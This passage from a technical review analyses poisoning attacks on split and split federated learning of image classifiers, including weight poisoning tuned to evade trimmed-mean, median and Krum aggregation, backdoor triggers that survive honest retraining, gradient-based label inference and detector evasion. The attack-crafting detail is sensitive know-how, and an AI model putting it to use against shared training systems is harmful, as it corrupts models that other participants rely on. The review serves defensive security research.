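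## Weight poisoning: changing the client-side model

A client can train honestly with the server and then poison its weights by passing on θ + Δθ instead of the trained weights θ.

### Two routes to other clients

In SFL, the fed server merges the false weights with those of the other clients. Plain averaging dilutes the attacker's change to the weights, Δθ, but the attacker can compensate by making Δθ larger. The median and the trimmed mean block this, so the attacker has to choose Δθ more carefully against them.

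Sequential SL has no merge, so the next client starts from exactly the weights it receives. In the toy model with one weight on each side, suppose the server's weight is 1 and the attacker passes on a client weight of −9 instead of 1. For the next client's record, with input 1 and label 1, the model gives the correct label a probability of almost 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, two training steps on that record raise the probability to 0.99. The client's weight only moves from −9 to −8.89, but the server's weight falls from 1 to −0.53, which makes the product of the two weights positive. If the attacker passes on a weight of +9 at its next turn, the model fails again.

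Repairing a real network takes more than flipping one sign, but its server-side layers can also adapt to damaged client-side features. They probably adapt better when the server holds more layers. Client order also matters, because if the attacker trains last, no honest client trains afterward to start the repair.

A client can get the same result by tampering with the gradient the server returns. In the toy model with both weights at 1, the server returns −0.269, and an honest client with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its weight to 1.027. If the client reverses the gradient's sign first, its weight falls to 0.973. The fed server or the next client receives only the final weight, 0.973, which would be the same if the client had trained honestly and then subtracted 0.054.

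If the client replaces the returned gradient *g* with *g*′, its final weights differ from the honest weights θ by Δθ = ηJᵀ(*g* − *g*′), where η is the learning rate and the matrix *J* describes how the smashed data changes with each weight. A client that uses a different learning rate or skips the agreed clipping also submits θ + Δθ for some Δθ.

Editing the weights directly gives the attacker more freedom than altering the returned gradients. If a pixel is 0 in all of the client's images, no returned gradient can change a fully connected weight attached to that pixel, but the client can overwrite the weight. In Rieger and colleagues' threat model for sequential SL, the attacker can alter the gradients it receives and can also replace its layers entirely before forwarding them.

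### An update built to survive the aggregation rule

Khan and colleagues tested weight poisoning in SFL with an attack that two of them, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had published for federated learning in 2021. Every malicious client submits the update

∇ᵐ = ∇ᵇ + γ∇ᵖ

where ∇ᵇ is the average of the honest clients' updates, ∇ᵖ is the direction of the perturbation and γ is its size. For the direction, they used the standard deviation of the clients' updates with a minus sign, calculated separately for each weight, because it made the attack stronger than the alternatives. The attacker then chooses the γ that moves the merged update as far as possible from the honest average under the rule the fed server uses. To do this it has to know the honest clients' updates, so Khan and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the attack's efficacy.

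Suppose eight honest clients and two malicious ones submit updates for one weight. The honest updates are −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.87. With γ = 2, both malicious clients submit 1 − 2 × 1.87, which is −2.74.

A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end removes both malicious updates, but it also removes the honest values 3 and 4. The remaining six average 0.17, so the weight moves only about a sixth as far as it should. The median falls from 1 to 0.5. With γ = 1, the trimmed mean would be 0.38. Once γ passes about 1.6, the malicious values lie below every honest one, and raising γ further changes neither the trimmed mean nor the median.

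The most an attacker can shift the merged weights therefore depends on how much the honest clients' updates vary. If those updates follow a normal distribution and 20% of clients are malicious, the largest possible shift is about 0.42 standard deviations under the trimmed mean and 0.32 under the median. When clients hold different kinds of data, their updates vary more, and the same attack shifts the merged weights further.

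These shifts can add up, because the perturbation pushes every weight's update in the same direction in every round. It slows or reverses the change in some weights and makes others overshoot.

### Results by cut layer

Khan and colleagues ran the attack with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They trained the image networks AlexNet and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, and a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on FEMNIST. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes from about 3,500 users with different handwriting, 100 of whom took part in each round.

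They cut each network at three places and repeated the attack in federated learning, where the client holds the whole network. The CIFAR-10 cuts come after pooling layers, which shrink the image between groups of convolutional layers. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Network | Client holds | Trimmed mean: accuracy without attack | Accuracy loss | Median: accuracy without attack | Accuracy loss |
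|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Up to 1st pooling layer | 63.05 | 9.05 | 63.42 | 7.42 |
| AlexNet | Up to 2nd | 63.39 | 29.39 | 62.34 | 26.34 |
| AlexNet | Up to 3rd | 61.71 | 41.42 | 62.1 | 29.1 |
| AlexNet | Whole network | 62.4 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 29.19 |
| VGG11 | Up to 2nd pooling layer | 75.68 | 14.68 | 75.41 | 6.81 |
| VGG11 | Up to 3rd | 71.49 | 40.93 | 71.92 | 36.92 |
| VGG11 | Up to 4th | 67 | 46 | 65.5 | 39.5 |
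| VGG11 | Whole network | 73 | 47 | 71.5 | 39.5 |
| Small network | 1 layer | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| Small network | 2 layers | 87.3 | 2.3 | 87.3 | 1.6 |
| Small network | 3 layers | 84 | 8 | 84.9 | 5.2 |
| Small network | Whole network | 81 | 18 | 75 | 8 |

The paper's text highlights the rise from 9.05 to 41.42 points under the trimmed mean. Both the text and the results table attribute these figures to AlexNet, but the text calls the two cuts "VGG v1" and "VGG v3".

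The loss grows as the client holds more of the network, with one exception. For VGG11 under the median, it is 39.5 points both at the deepest cut and in federated learning. Khan and colleagues attribute the growth to the larger number of weights the attacker can alter. This is plausible, but the loss is far from proportional to the number of weights. In a standard VGG11 with one fully connected layer at the end, the client would hold about 0.8% of the weights at the first cut, 10% at the second and 49% at the third. Under the trimmed mean, the attack did 31%, 87% and 98% as much damage at these cuts as it did in federated learning, where the client holds all the weights.

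Some of this gap is expected. If the attack shifts each weight by a similar amount, the total distance the model moves grows with the square root of the number of weights, so changing a tenth of the weights gives about a third of the distance, which is still much less than 87%.

The effect of cut depth may depend more on the server's ability to adapt than on the number of weights the attacker can edit. At a shallow cut, many server-side layers train on smashed data from the corrupted client-side model and can learn to work with its features. A deeper cut leaves fewer layers to do this. Wan and colleagues found that deeper cuts strengthened all the attacks they tested, to varying degrees. These included label flipping, which doesn't edit any weights, so the number of editable weights can't fully explain the effect.

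The median lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean wherever the attack had any effect. This is probably because the attack makes the trimmed mean discard honest values from one side, which under the normal distribution shifts it further than the median. Khan and colleagues instead suggest that outliers can remain after trimming, but their trimmed mean drops as many values at each end as there are malicious clients, so every remaining value must lie within the honest range. The median did worse when Wan and colleagues ran the same type of attack on a different network, where it lost 30.78 points and the trimmed mean lost 27.77.

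#### Different data and different numbers of attackers

The FEMNIST results understate what the attack can do. Khan and colleagues first used a learning rate of 0.01, as for CIFAR-10, and attacked in every round, which drove accuracy below 10%. They then lowered the learning rate to 0.001 and let training run for several rounds before the attack began. The table gives only the results of this milder test, so the zero accuracy loss at the shallowest cut doesn't show that a small client-side model is safe.

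They also conclude that attacks are stronger on identically distributed data, but their first FEMNIST attempt contradicts this. Comparing CIFAR-10 with FEMNIST can't settle the question because the images, the network and the attack also differ. Wan and colleagues varied only the distribution of CIFAR-10 and found the opposite, with every attack doing less damage as the clients' data became more alike. This matches the calculation above, in which disagreement among honest clients gives the attacker more room.

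The share of malicious clients also had a large effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall when 2% of clients were malicious and dropped sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut had an accuracy of about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

### Is SFL five times more robust than federated learning?

Khan and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack's accuracy drop is five times smaller in SFL than in federated learning. They argue that a federated client submits a complete model, which gives an attacker many weights in which to hide a perturbation, while an SFL client submits only its first layers.

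As a test of the claim, the next table shows the accuracy loss in federated learning divided by the loss in SFL. A value of 5 means that SFL lost a fifth as much accuracy.

| Network and aggregation rule | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| AlexNet, median | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| VGG11, median | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
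| Small network, trimmed mean | No loss in SFL | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Small network, median | No loss in SFL | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The ratio is at least 5 in six of the 18 settings, and four of those six come from the milder attack on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, it exceeds 5 only at the shallow cut, and only for one aggregation rule per network. At the deep cut, the advantage almost disappears.

SFL's advantage over federated learning also shrinks when there are many attackers. With AlexNet and the trimmed mean, raising the malicious share from 10% to 15% lowered accuracy by another 11 points in federated learning but only 4 in SFL. But at 30%, SFL with the middle cut has already fallen to random guessing, so federated learning can't do meaningfully worse.

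Federated learning and SFL differ in more than the number of weights the client submits. In federated learning, the aggregation rule applies to the whole network. In Khan and colleagues' version of SFL, it applies only to the client-side model, and the server trains its own layers without merging copies of them. This could affect accuracy even without an attack. The small network's accuracy before the attack was 75% under the median in federated learning and between 84.9% and 87.3% in SFL. Part of the difference in accuracy losses may therefore come from how the two systems train.

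Wan and colleagues object that this argument underestimates how much of the network a client can influence. It counts only the weights the client submits, but the server-side model also learns from the client's smashed data. The objection applies especially well to Khan and colleagues' own system, where no aggregation rule protects the server's layers.

The experiments support this objection only in part. Wan and colleagues' combined attack, MISA, adds false smashed data to its weight poisoning and lowered accuracy by 32.97 points under the trimmed mean and 37.86 under the median. Khan and colleagues' attack, which poisons only weights, lowered it by 27.77 and 30.78 points in the same system. MISA was therefore only five to seven points stronger, although it didn't need to know the aggregation rule. Wan and colleagues didn't run either attack in federated learning, so their results can't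 show what the ratio between the two systems should be.

Their most damaging result came from Khan and colleagues' type of attack, which reduced accuracy from 52.13% to 10% under Krum, which Khan and colleagues had not tried. With the cut after the third of five convolutional layers, an attacker could therefore make the model useless by changing only the client-side weights.

A rough calculation suggests why Krum is so vulnerable. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours. If honest updates vary independently around their average, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the squared distance between two of them is about 2σ² per weight. A malicious update at the average minus γσ is only about (1 + γ²)σ² per weight from an honest one. The 20 malicious clients can also submit identical updates, so that the distance between them is zero. Under these assumptions, Krum selects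 a malicious update for any γ up to about 1.3. It then adopts that update in full, which shifts the weights about three times as far as the trimmed mean would allow.

Khan and colleagues recommend shallow cuts, which also reduce the computation each client has to do. MISA's results are consistent with this advice, since that attack also became stronger with deeper cuts. But Thapa and colleagues conceded that the smaller client-side model that results from a shallow cut protects the clients' data less well against reconstruction. A hospital network that made the cut shallower to guard against a malicious member would therefore have to trust the server more.

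SFL therefore resists weight poisoning at shallow cuts under the trimmed mean and the median, but this resistance isn't a general property of split networks. The factor of five comes from some of the best cases in one set of experiments, which Khan and colleagues ran with a fixed random seed and without reporting variation between runs.

### Backdoors passed from client to client

Research on sequential SL has focused on backdoors. Rieger et al. and Sheybani et al. both studied the U-shaped form, in which each client passes its head and tail to the next client and the server keeps the backbone.

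In the main experiments, the malicious clients trained on poisoned data and passed on the resulting layers. Under the four-class scheme, this is data and label poisoning rather than a direct edit to the weights. The results show how well the corruption persists after the handover, but they don't isolate the effect of the exchanged weights.

Rieger and colleagues used ten clients, two of them malicious. By default, each malicious client poisoned 75% of its data. The table gives their results without a defence.

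| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Car in front of a striped background | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coloured rectangle | 100.0% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Coloured rectangle | 93.3% | 76.8% |
| MNIST | White rectangle | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White rectangle | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Coloured rectangle | 30.0% | 58.0% |

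The striped background is a semantic trigger, a feature that occurs naturally in some photographs. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of this background as birds, without altering any image when the model was in use. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.3% without an attack, and both backdoors lowered it by less than three points.

Sheybani and colleagues found higher success rates, between 87% and 100% on their six datasets. The choice of trigger probably explains much of the difference on CIFAR-10, where Sheybani and colleagues used a red rectangle and Rieger and colleagues mostly used the semantic trigger. With GoogLeNet, for example, the rectangle worked 98.61% of the time and the semantic trigger 16.7%.

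An effective backdoor doesn't have to ruin the model's accuracy. In Rieger and colleagues' test on MNIST, the attack succeeded 86.2% of the time while accuracy stayed at 98.7%. Accuracy fell to 67.72% in Sheybani and colleagues' test on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks, which may explain the difference.

Sheybani and colleagues also adapted two attacks from federated learning. The first, Little-is-Enough, originally hid false updates within the normal variation among honest clients. Sequential SL has no parallel updates to hide among, and their version relied on poisoning a smaller share of the data. It succeeded 78% of the time when 25% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned and 81% of the time when 50% was. The second attack targeted rare images that honest clients didn't have, such as aeroplanes of one airline, so that the model classified them as trucks. It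 also used projected gradient descent, a training method that keeps the weights within a set range, and succeeded 95% of the time.

#### What survives honest training

A backdoor in sequential SL has to survive training by the honest clients that follow. Rieger and colleagues' results suggest that it lasts longer when those clients have little data that contradicts it. Their attack to make the model swap two CIFAR-10 classes succeeded 22.7% of the time, averaged over all pairs of classes, compared with 59.3% for the semantic trigger. Honest clients have many ordinary pictures of both classes and correct the swap as they train, but they have very few pictures of cars in front of striped backgrounds.

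More poisoned data didn't always help the attacker. With the semantic trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.7% as the poisoned share of the malicious clients' data went from 25% to 50%, then fell to 59.3% at 75% and 24.0% at 100%. Rieger and colleagues suspect that training almost entirely on the target class makes the model overfit, producing changes that honest clients can easily reverse. An attacker therefore does better by mixing in clean data and passing on a model that still performs its normal task.

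#### A backdoor confined to the client's last layers

One experiment by Rieger and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of weight poisoning. The server can inspect its own backbone but never sees the clients' layers, so an attacker might try to keep all signs of the backdoor in the tail. The malicious clients alternated between clean and poisoned batches. On poisoned batches, they used the server's backbone to make predictions but updated only the tail and sent no gradient back, so the head and backbone learned only from clean data.

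The attack had a success rate of 0%, even without a defence. In ResNet-18, the default network for CIFAR-10, the tail is a single layer that combines the features it receives from the backbone, and it has only 5,130 of the network's roughly 11.2 million weights. If the backbone has never learned to distinguish triggered images from others, those features give the tail little basis for telling them apart. Honest clients also retrain the tail on every turn.

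Rieger and colleagues conclude from their experiments that an attacker has to change the backbone to plant a backdoor. Their experiment on the tail alone doesn't establish this. A malicious client could also alter its head, for example by making one of its filters respond strongly to the trigger. A backbone trained only on clean data might pass that signal on to the tail, and the attacker could set the tail's weights to match.

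There is even less evidence on attacks that only try to make the model worse. Rieger and colleagues excluded these from their threat model because they are easy to detect, but still tested a client that trained to maximise its loss. They report only that accuracy stayed at 64% with their defence in place, so it is unclear how much damage such a client could do to an unprotected sequential system.

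## What each attack requires the attacker to know

Xie and Lyu mention attackers with "varying levels of knowledge and capability", and Xie and colleagues mention malicious clients with "heterogeneous knowledge", but neither paper defines any levels. Their formulas don't distinguish them either, because θ + Δθ describes both a client that adds random noise to its weights and one that studies every other client's update before choosing Δθ. The second could do far more damage, so a result means little without the assumptions about what the attacker knows. Other papers state these assumptions, which are enough to define the levels.

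### What an attacker sees and what it can change

Bai and colleagues describe their attacker's knowledge and capability separately. In their vertical system, the attacker knows which records the server will use in each batch but can't change the selection. The attacker can choose which of its own smashed data to poison and when.

Capability varies little between studies. Wan and colleagues let attackers manipulate their own training, data and uploads, but not the servers or honest clients. Khan and colleagues draw the same boundary, although their attacker can see the honest clients' gradients. Knowledge varies much more, and the papers assume seven kinds:

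- the client's own data
- its own model and the gradients the server returns
- data that colluding clients pool
- the honest clients' updates
- the aggregation rule
- labelled auxiliary data, meaning records whose labels the attacker learned outside training
- the detector that the server uses to find poisoned contributions

Every client has the first two kinds of knowledge by taking part, though an attacker who can only edit a client's files may have just the first. The other kinds don't build on one another. For example, an attacker could read about the server's detector in a published paper and still be unable to see another client's update.

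The table shows the least an attacker needs for each manipulation and the most that a study has assumed.

| Manipulation | Least it needs | Most a study has assumed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Its own records | The detector's scores or limits, with a default attack that also alters smashed data | Xie and Lyu; Xie and colleagues |
| Labels | Its own labels and the list of classes | All weights and gradients in every round, in a network that isn't split | El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi |
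| Smashed data | The size and format the server expects | Labelled auxiliary data and full knowledge of the detector | *SecureSplit* |
| Client-side weights | Its own copy of the weights | Honest clients' updates and the aggregation rule | Khan and colleagues |

The minimum is enough to make a change, but not necessarily a harmful one.

### Where the honest clients' updates would come from

In SFL, an honest client sends its weights only to the fed server. To see them, an attacker would have to compromise that server, the connection or the client. Khan and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) lists the need for honest clients' updates or training data among the main limitations of existing attacks on federated learning.

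Wan and colleagues say they make minimal assumptions about what the attackers know, and specify that the attackers don't know the aggregation rule. But the weight-poisoning part of MISA, their combined attack, shifts the average of the honest clients' models and uses those same models to limit the size of the shift. The limit, called Min-Sum, is inspired by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine*. Under Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances from the malicious model to all honest models can't exceed the largest such sum for any honest model. Wan and colleagues never explain how the attackers get the honest clients' models.

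For any model, the sum of squared distances to the honest models equals the number of honest clients times the model's squared distance from the honest average, plus a constant that is the same for every model. The constraint therefore allows the malicious model to be at most as far from the honest average as the furthest honest model. If four honest clients each have a single weight, with values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the furthest value is 3 away, so the attacker can submit anything from 0 to 6. The attacker needs to know only the honest average and the distance from it to the furthest honest model.

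An attacker can sometimes work out the average of the other clients' weights. Suppose the fed server takes the plain mean of five clients with equal amounts of data. An attacker that submitted a weight of 2 and receives a merged weight of 1.2 knows that the other four sum to 5 × 1.2 − 2 = 4, so their average is 1. The attacker learns this a round late, and the calculation doesn't work for the median or the trimmed mean. Krum's merged model is an exact copy of one client's model, so whenever Krum selects an honest client, the attacker receives that client's weights in full.

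Wan and colleagues tested MISA under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, so their attackers couldn't have used the subtraction. They could instead have used the merged model as an approximation, and estimated the largest distance by first training honestly and comparing their own models. This might work well with 20 attackers and similar data on all clients. If the data is non-IID, the most unusual honest client's model could lie far outside the range of the attackers' models, and they would set the limit too low. A lone attacker has only one model, so it would have to train several on different parts of its data to make the comparison.

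MISA could therefore probably run without access to the honest clients' models, but its results don't show how well it would work. If Wan and colleagues took those models directly from their simulation, the accuracy losses they report may overstate what attackers with less information could achieve.

Sequential SL reveals more because each client receives the previous client's full weights. Two colluding clients on either side of an honest one can also calculate its exact update by subtracting the weights the first passed on from those the second received.

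### What knowing the aggregation rule adds

Wan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much it helps to know the rule. The table shows the accuracy losses, in percentage points, from two attacks that changed only the client-side weights, in the same system with the same number of attackers. In Khan and colleagues' type of attack, the attacker chooses a perturbation to suit the rule. The weight-poisoning part of MISA doesn't use the rule.

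| Aggregation rule | Attack fitted to the rule | Weight-poisoning part of MISA |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 42.13 | 4.82 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.77 | 29.96 |
| Median | 30.78 | 22.66 |

Knowing the aggregation rule made a large difference only under Krum. MISA's constraint allows a malicious model to be as far from the other models as the most unusual honest client's model is, and Krum would probably reject a model that far away. An attacker that knows the server uses Krum can keep its model close enough to the others to be selected.

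Under the trimmed mean, the attack that didn't know the aggregation rule did slightly more damage. Khan and colleagues' upper bound therefore applies to versions of their own attack that have less information, and other kinds of weight poisoning can exceed it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, though, because MISA also chooses among three perturbation directions while the other attack uses one.

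Wan and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume that attackers know the server's defence. That assumption still seems more realistic than assuming they can see honest clients' updates. A group of hospitals might tell its members how it merges their models, but it would have no reason to show them each other's weights.

### Inferring labels before poisoning

In vertical SL, a client without labels has to infer some before it can plant a backdoor. *SecureSplit* assumes that the client starts with limited labelled auxiliary data.

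The returned gradients make this inference possible. In the earlier softmax example, a picture of a cat gave gradients of −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1 for the cat, dog and truck scores. Only the true class has a negative gradient, so anyone who saw these numbers would know the label. The client doesn't see them, because the server passes them back through its own layers first. But the gradients the client receives still tend to point in similar directions for records of the same class.

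Suppose the server gives a second cat picture probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Its gradients are −0.5, +0.2 and +0.3, and their cosine similarity to the first cat's gradients is 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. For a dog picture with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the gradients' similarity to the first cat's is −0.79.

*Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) uses this pattern to infer labels. The client collects the returned gradients, scales them to the same length, and uses k-means clustering to sort them into as many groups as there are classes. It then identifies the groups using one labelled record from each class. In some very unbalanced datasets it doesn't need any labelled records, presumably because it can identify the groups by their sizes.

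Liu and Lyu tested the attack on six datasets and reported close to 100% accuracy from gradients across various cut layers, batch sizes and stages of training. The attacker doesn't need to know the server-side model. According to Liu and Lyu, one earlier attack required the attacker to know the other party's network architecture, and another needed all the gradients and smashed data and the full distribution of the labels.

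Bai and colleagues' attacker has to swap smashed data during training to test its guesses. Liu and Lyu's attacker follows the protocol throughout, so the server would struggle to notice the attack. *SecureSplit* doesn't specify how many labelled records count as "limited". Liu and Lyu's results suggest that even one labelled record per class may be enough, although they didn't go on to plant a backdoor.

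### What it means to know the detector

An attacker that knows the detector can adjust its poisoned data to pass it. *SecureSplit* describes an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system. The paper's defence transforms the smashed data and rejects any record too far from the median, so the attacker uses a binary search to find the strongest trigger that stays within the limit. For example, if the maximum strength is 4 and the strongest trigger that passes has a strength of 2.6, the attacker tries 2, which passes, then 3, which fails, then 2.5, and so on.

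To run this search, the attacker must know the current median and limit. Both depend on the smashed data that all participants send in the same round, so knowing how the detector works isn't enough.

The same problem applies to the adaptive attacks on HealSplit and TOFD. A record's anomaly score in HealSplit depends on which other records lie near it, and the server in TOFD calculates its margin from the smashed data of clients it considers honest. None of the three papers describes an attacker that knows the detection method but has to estimate the honest clients' data. A real attacker would more likely have to make that estimate, and it might trigger the detector by mistake or weaken its attack more than necessary.

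### Collusion between clients with unequal knowledge

Attackers may also differ in what they know. Suppose three of the ten clinics in an SFL system collude. The attacker at clinic A can edit stored records but not the training software. The attackers at B and C control their training software, and the one at C also knows that the fed server uses the median.

| Clinic | Knows | Can alter | Could learn from the others |
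|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its own records and labels | Inputs and labels | From B, which classes the model already recognises well, where false labels have the most influence |
| B | Its own data, client-side model and returned gradients | All four quantities | From C, the aggregation rule; from A and C, more data on each class |
| C | The same as B, plus the aggregation rule | All four quantities | From A and B, how much honestly trained models vary |

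For smashed-data poisoning, pooling gives better estimates of what normal data looks like. MISA's attackers build each poisoned value from the mean and standard deviation of their smashed data for that class. If B has 30 records of a class with a mean of 2 and C has 10 with a mean of 4, the pooled mean is 2.5. B and C can pool their estimates by exchanging only counts, means and standard deviations. A can't run its own model, so it would have to give B its records to process.

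Weight poisoning shows more clearly how extra information helps an attacker. Suppose the seven honest clinics submit 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 for one weight. If A, B and C trained honestly, they would submit 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7, and the median of all ten values would be 1.45. B can find A's value by training a copy of the model on A's records. The three clinics can see from their own values that 1.0 is not unusual.

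If C alone submits 1.0 instead of 1.7, the median falls to 1.3. If B also submits 1.0, it falls to 1.1. This further drop comes from having a second attacker, while the information C shares helps B choose a less noticeable value. If B thought the server used the mean, it might submit −100 to do more damage. Under the median, two submissions of −100 would also give 1.1 but be much easier to notice.

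Clinic A can't submit false weights or smashed data, but it can still add mislabelled records or use the same trigger as the other two clinics. The three clinics only have to agree on the trigger and the target class, so A can contribute fully to a backdoor planted through inputs and labels.

Colluding also means that if A shares its patients' records, it gives up the privacy that split learning is meant to protect. Coordinated submissions can also be easy to detect if their values are identical, so Wan and colleagues mix 5% of each record's real smashed data into its poisoned version.

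None of the studies of malicious clients compared in this section describes a test of attackers who work together but have different knowledge. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, the attackers pool their smashed data but all have the same knowledge. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the attackers all use the same information to build their updates. Bai and colleagues used one attacker and say that the attack extends easily to several.

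*SecureSplit* tests three malicious clients out of eight but doesn't describe any differences in what they know. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, VILLAIN succeeded 97% of the time in this test, compared with 76% when one client in four was malicious. BadVFL's success rate rose from 47% to 87% between the same two settings. The malicious share also rose, from 25% to 37.5%, so these results don't show whether the attackers gained anything by sharing information.

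## What happens when manipulations are combined

A malicious client doesn't have to settle for one manipulation. Xie and Lyu define multi-vector poisoning as

𝒜 = ⋃ᵢ Sᵢ𝒜ᵢ, with S ∈ {0, 1}⁴

where 𝒜₁ to 𝒜₄ are label, data, smashed-data and weight poisoning, and each Sᵢ is a switch that is on (1) or off (0). Xie and colleagues use the same formula with different symbols. Four switches have 16 settings. One of these is an honest client with everything off, which leaves 15 attacks. Four use a single manipulation, and the other 11 are combinations: six pairs, four triples and one attack that uses all four.

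Both papers test only three of the 11 possible combinations of the four manipulations, pairing smashed-data poisoning with each of the others. Wu and colleagues had earlier tested the same three pairs. The untested pairs include false inputs with false labels, the combination used in a standard backdoor attack.

### What the formula leaves out

The switches record which manipulations an attacker uses, but not their strength, their order or which client carries them out.

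Strength and direction matter even for a simple pair. A client that alters both its inputs and its smashed data sends

z′ = g(x + δx) + δz

In the toy model with *x*, *w*, *v* and *y* all equal to 1, setting either δx or δz to −2 changes the gradient for the server's weight from −0.269 to +0.731, a change of 1. If the client sets both to −2, it sends −3 and the gradient becomes +2.86, a change of 3.13. If it uses the same two manipulations but sets δz to +2, they cancel and the server receives 1, as it would from an honest client. The server's weight then moves in the right direction, but the client's own weight moves in the wrong one because the client multiplies the returned gradient by its altered input of −1.

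This pair gives the attacker no more power over the server than smashed-data poisoning alone, but the false inputs also damage the client-side layers.

The order of manipulations matters when one depends on another. For instance, smash poisoning alters the smashed data by adding a gradient saved from an earlier round, and that gradient depends on the label the client sent in that round. The table uses the same toy model and a step size of 5.

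| Attack | Smashed data sent | Label sent | Gradient for the server's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.269 |
| False label | 1 | 0 | +0.731 |
| Smash poisoning | −0.345 | 1 | +0.202 |
| Both, with a gradient saved under the true label | −0.345 | 0 | −0.143 |
| Both, with a gradient saved under the false label | 4.655 | 0 | +4.611 |

The gradient saved under the true label pushes the smashed data out of class 1 and towards class 0, so it fits the false label. The two manipulations then nearly cancel, and the server's weight moves in the right direction. The gradient saved under the false label pushes the smashed data deeper into class 1, which makes it fit the label 0 even less. This changes the server's gradient by more than three times the sum of the changes from the two separate attacks.

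The formula also doesn't specify whether every malicious client uses the same switches. If two malicious clients each choose one of the 15 attacks, there are 225 possible combinations. If one falsifies labels and the other falsifies smashed data, each manipulation comes from one client instead of two, and no single record carries both. Neither paper specifies how the manipulations were divided among its malicious clients.

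### How MISA attacks both halves

MISA (from "misalignment"), by Wan and colleagues, combines smashed-data poisoning with weight poisoning. The false smashed data biases the server's half of the network and the false weights bias the clients' half, so the two halves should no longer fit together.

For the server's half, the attackers pool their smashed data for each class and calculate the mean and standard deviation of every value. They then replace each record's smashed data *z* with

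z′ = 0.05z + 0.95 × mean − 1.5 × standard deviation

and leave its label alone. Suppose one value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for cats, and three cat pictures have the values 1, 2 and 4. The attackers send 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. The server therefore trains on cats that all sit in nearly the same place, well below where most real cats lie.

Wan and colleagues chose 1.5 standard deviations as a compromise between doing damage and avoiding detection. In a normal distribution, about 7% of honest values would be even further below the mean. But smashed data isn't always close to normal. If the model is cut after a ReLU, many values are 0 and none are negative. The attack would then change a value with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 to about −1, which no honest client could send.

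For the clients' half of the model, each attacker submits the average of the honest models plus a perturbation. The attacker must choose the perturbation's direction and size while keeping the submitted model within the Min-Sum limit on distance from the honest models.

The three candidate directions are the reversed honest average scaled to a length of 1, the negated standard deviation of each weight, and the reversed sign of each number in the average. If two weights have honest averages of 3 and −4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the directions are (−0.6, 0.8), (−1, −2) and (−1, 1).

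MISA chooses between the directions using Thompson Sampling, a method for picking the best of several options while still learning how good each one is. The attacker keeps an estimate of how well each direction works, along with its uncertainty. In each round, it draws a random number from each estimate, uses the direction with the highest draw and updates that direction's estimate with the result. The attacker therefore uses successful directions often but still sometimes tries ones it has rarely used.

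Earlier attacks searched for the size only between 0.5 and 1.5 times an initial guess, so with a guess of 10 they would never find a best value of 40. MISA first uses a binary search to find roughly the right size, then refines it.

This procedure does not check whether the manipulations of the smashed data and the weights reinforce each other. The rule for the smashed data is fixed. The reward in Thompson Sampling is the deviation in the global model's direction, and attackers receive only the client-side half of that model, so they can presumably measure only the effect of their weights. Any misalignment is a by-product of attacking both halves of the model.

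#### When two manipulations reinforce each other

The toy model can show why such a by-product might be large and why it might not appear at all. Suppose four honest clients hold records with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and a fifth client is malicious. The attacker can hold the merged client-side weight at −1 instead of 1 by resubmitting false weights every round. It can also send smashed data of 10 or −10, always with the correct label. The server trains its weight *v* on everything it receives.

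| Client-side weight | Honest clients send | Attacker sends | Server's weight | Honest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Keeps rising | Correct |
| 1 | 1 | −10 | Settles at −0.13 | Wrong |
| −1 | −1 | 10 | Settles at 0.13 | Wrong |
| −1 | −1 | −10 | Falls below zero | Correct |

If the attacker poisons only the weights, the server eventually adapts by making *v* negative, and the model's outputs for the honest records are correct. Poisoning only the smashed data, by sending 10, does no harm because the honest clients also send positive numbers. But if the attacker does both, the false smashed data keeps *v* positive, which prevents the server from adapting to the poisoned weights and ruins the model.

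The last row shows the reverse. Sending −10 wrecks a healthy system, but it helps the server adapt to a client-side weight of −1, so in this case the attacker would do more damage by leaving the weights alone.

### Did the two halves of MISA add up?

Wan and colleagues tested MISA on CIFAR-10 for 200 iterations, then ran each half of the attack alone. The 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, held different mixtures of classes. The table gives the accuracy losses in percentage points.

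| Aggregation rule | Smashed data only | Weights only | Sum of the two | Both (MISA) | Difference from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.90 | 4.82 | 10.72 | 15.19 | +4.47 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.57 | 29.96 | 34.53 | 32.97 | −1.56 |
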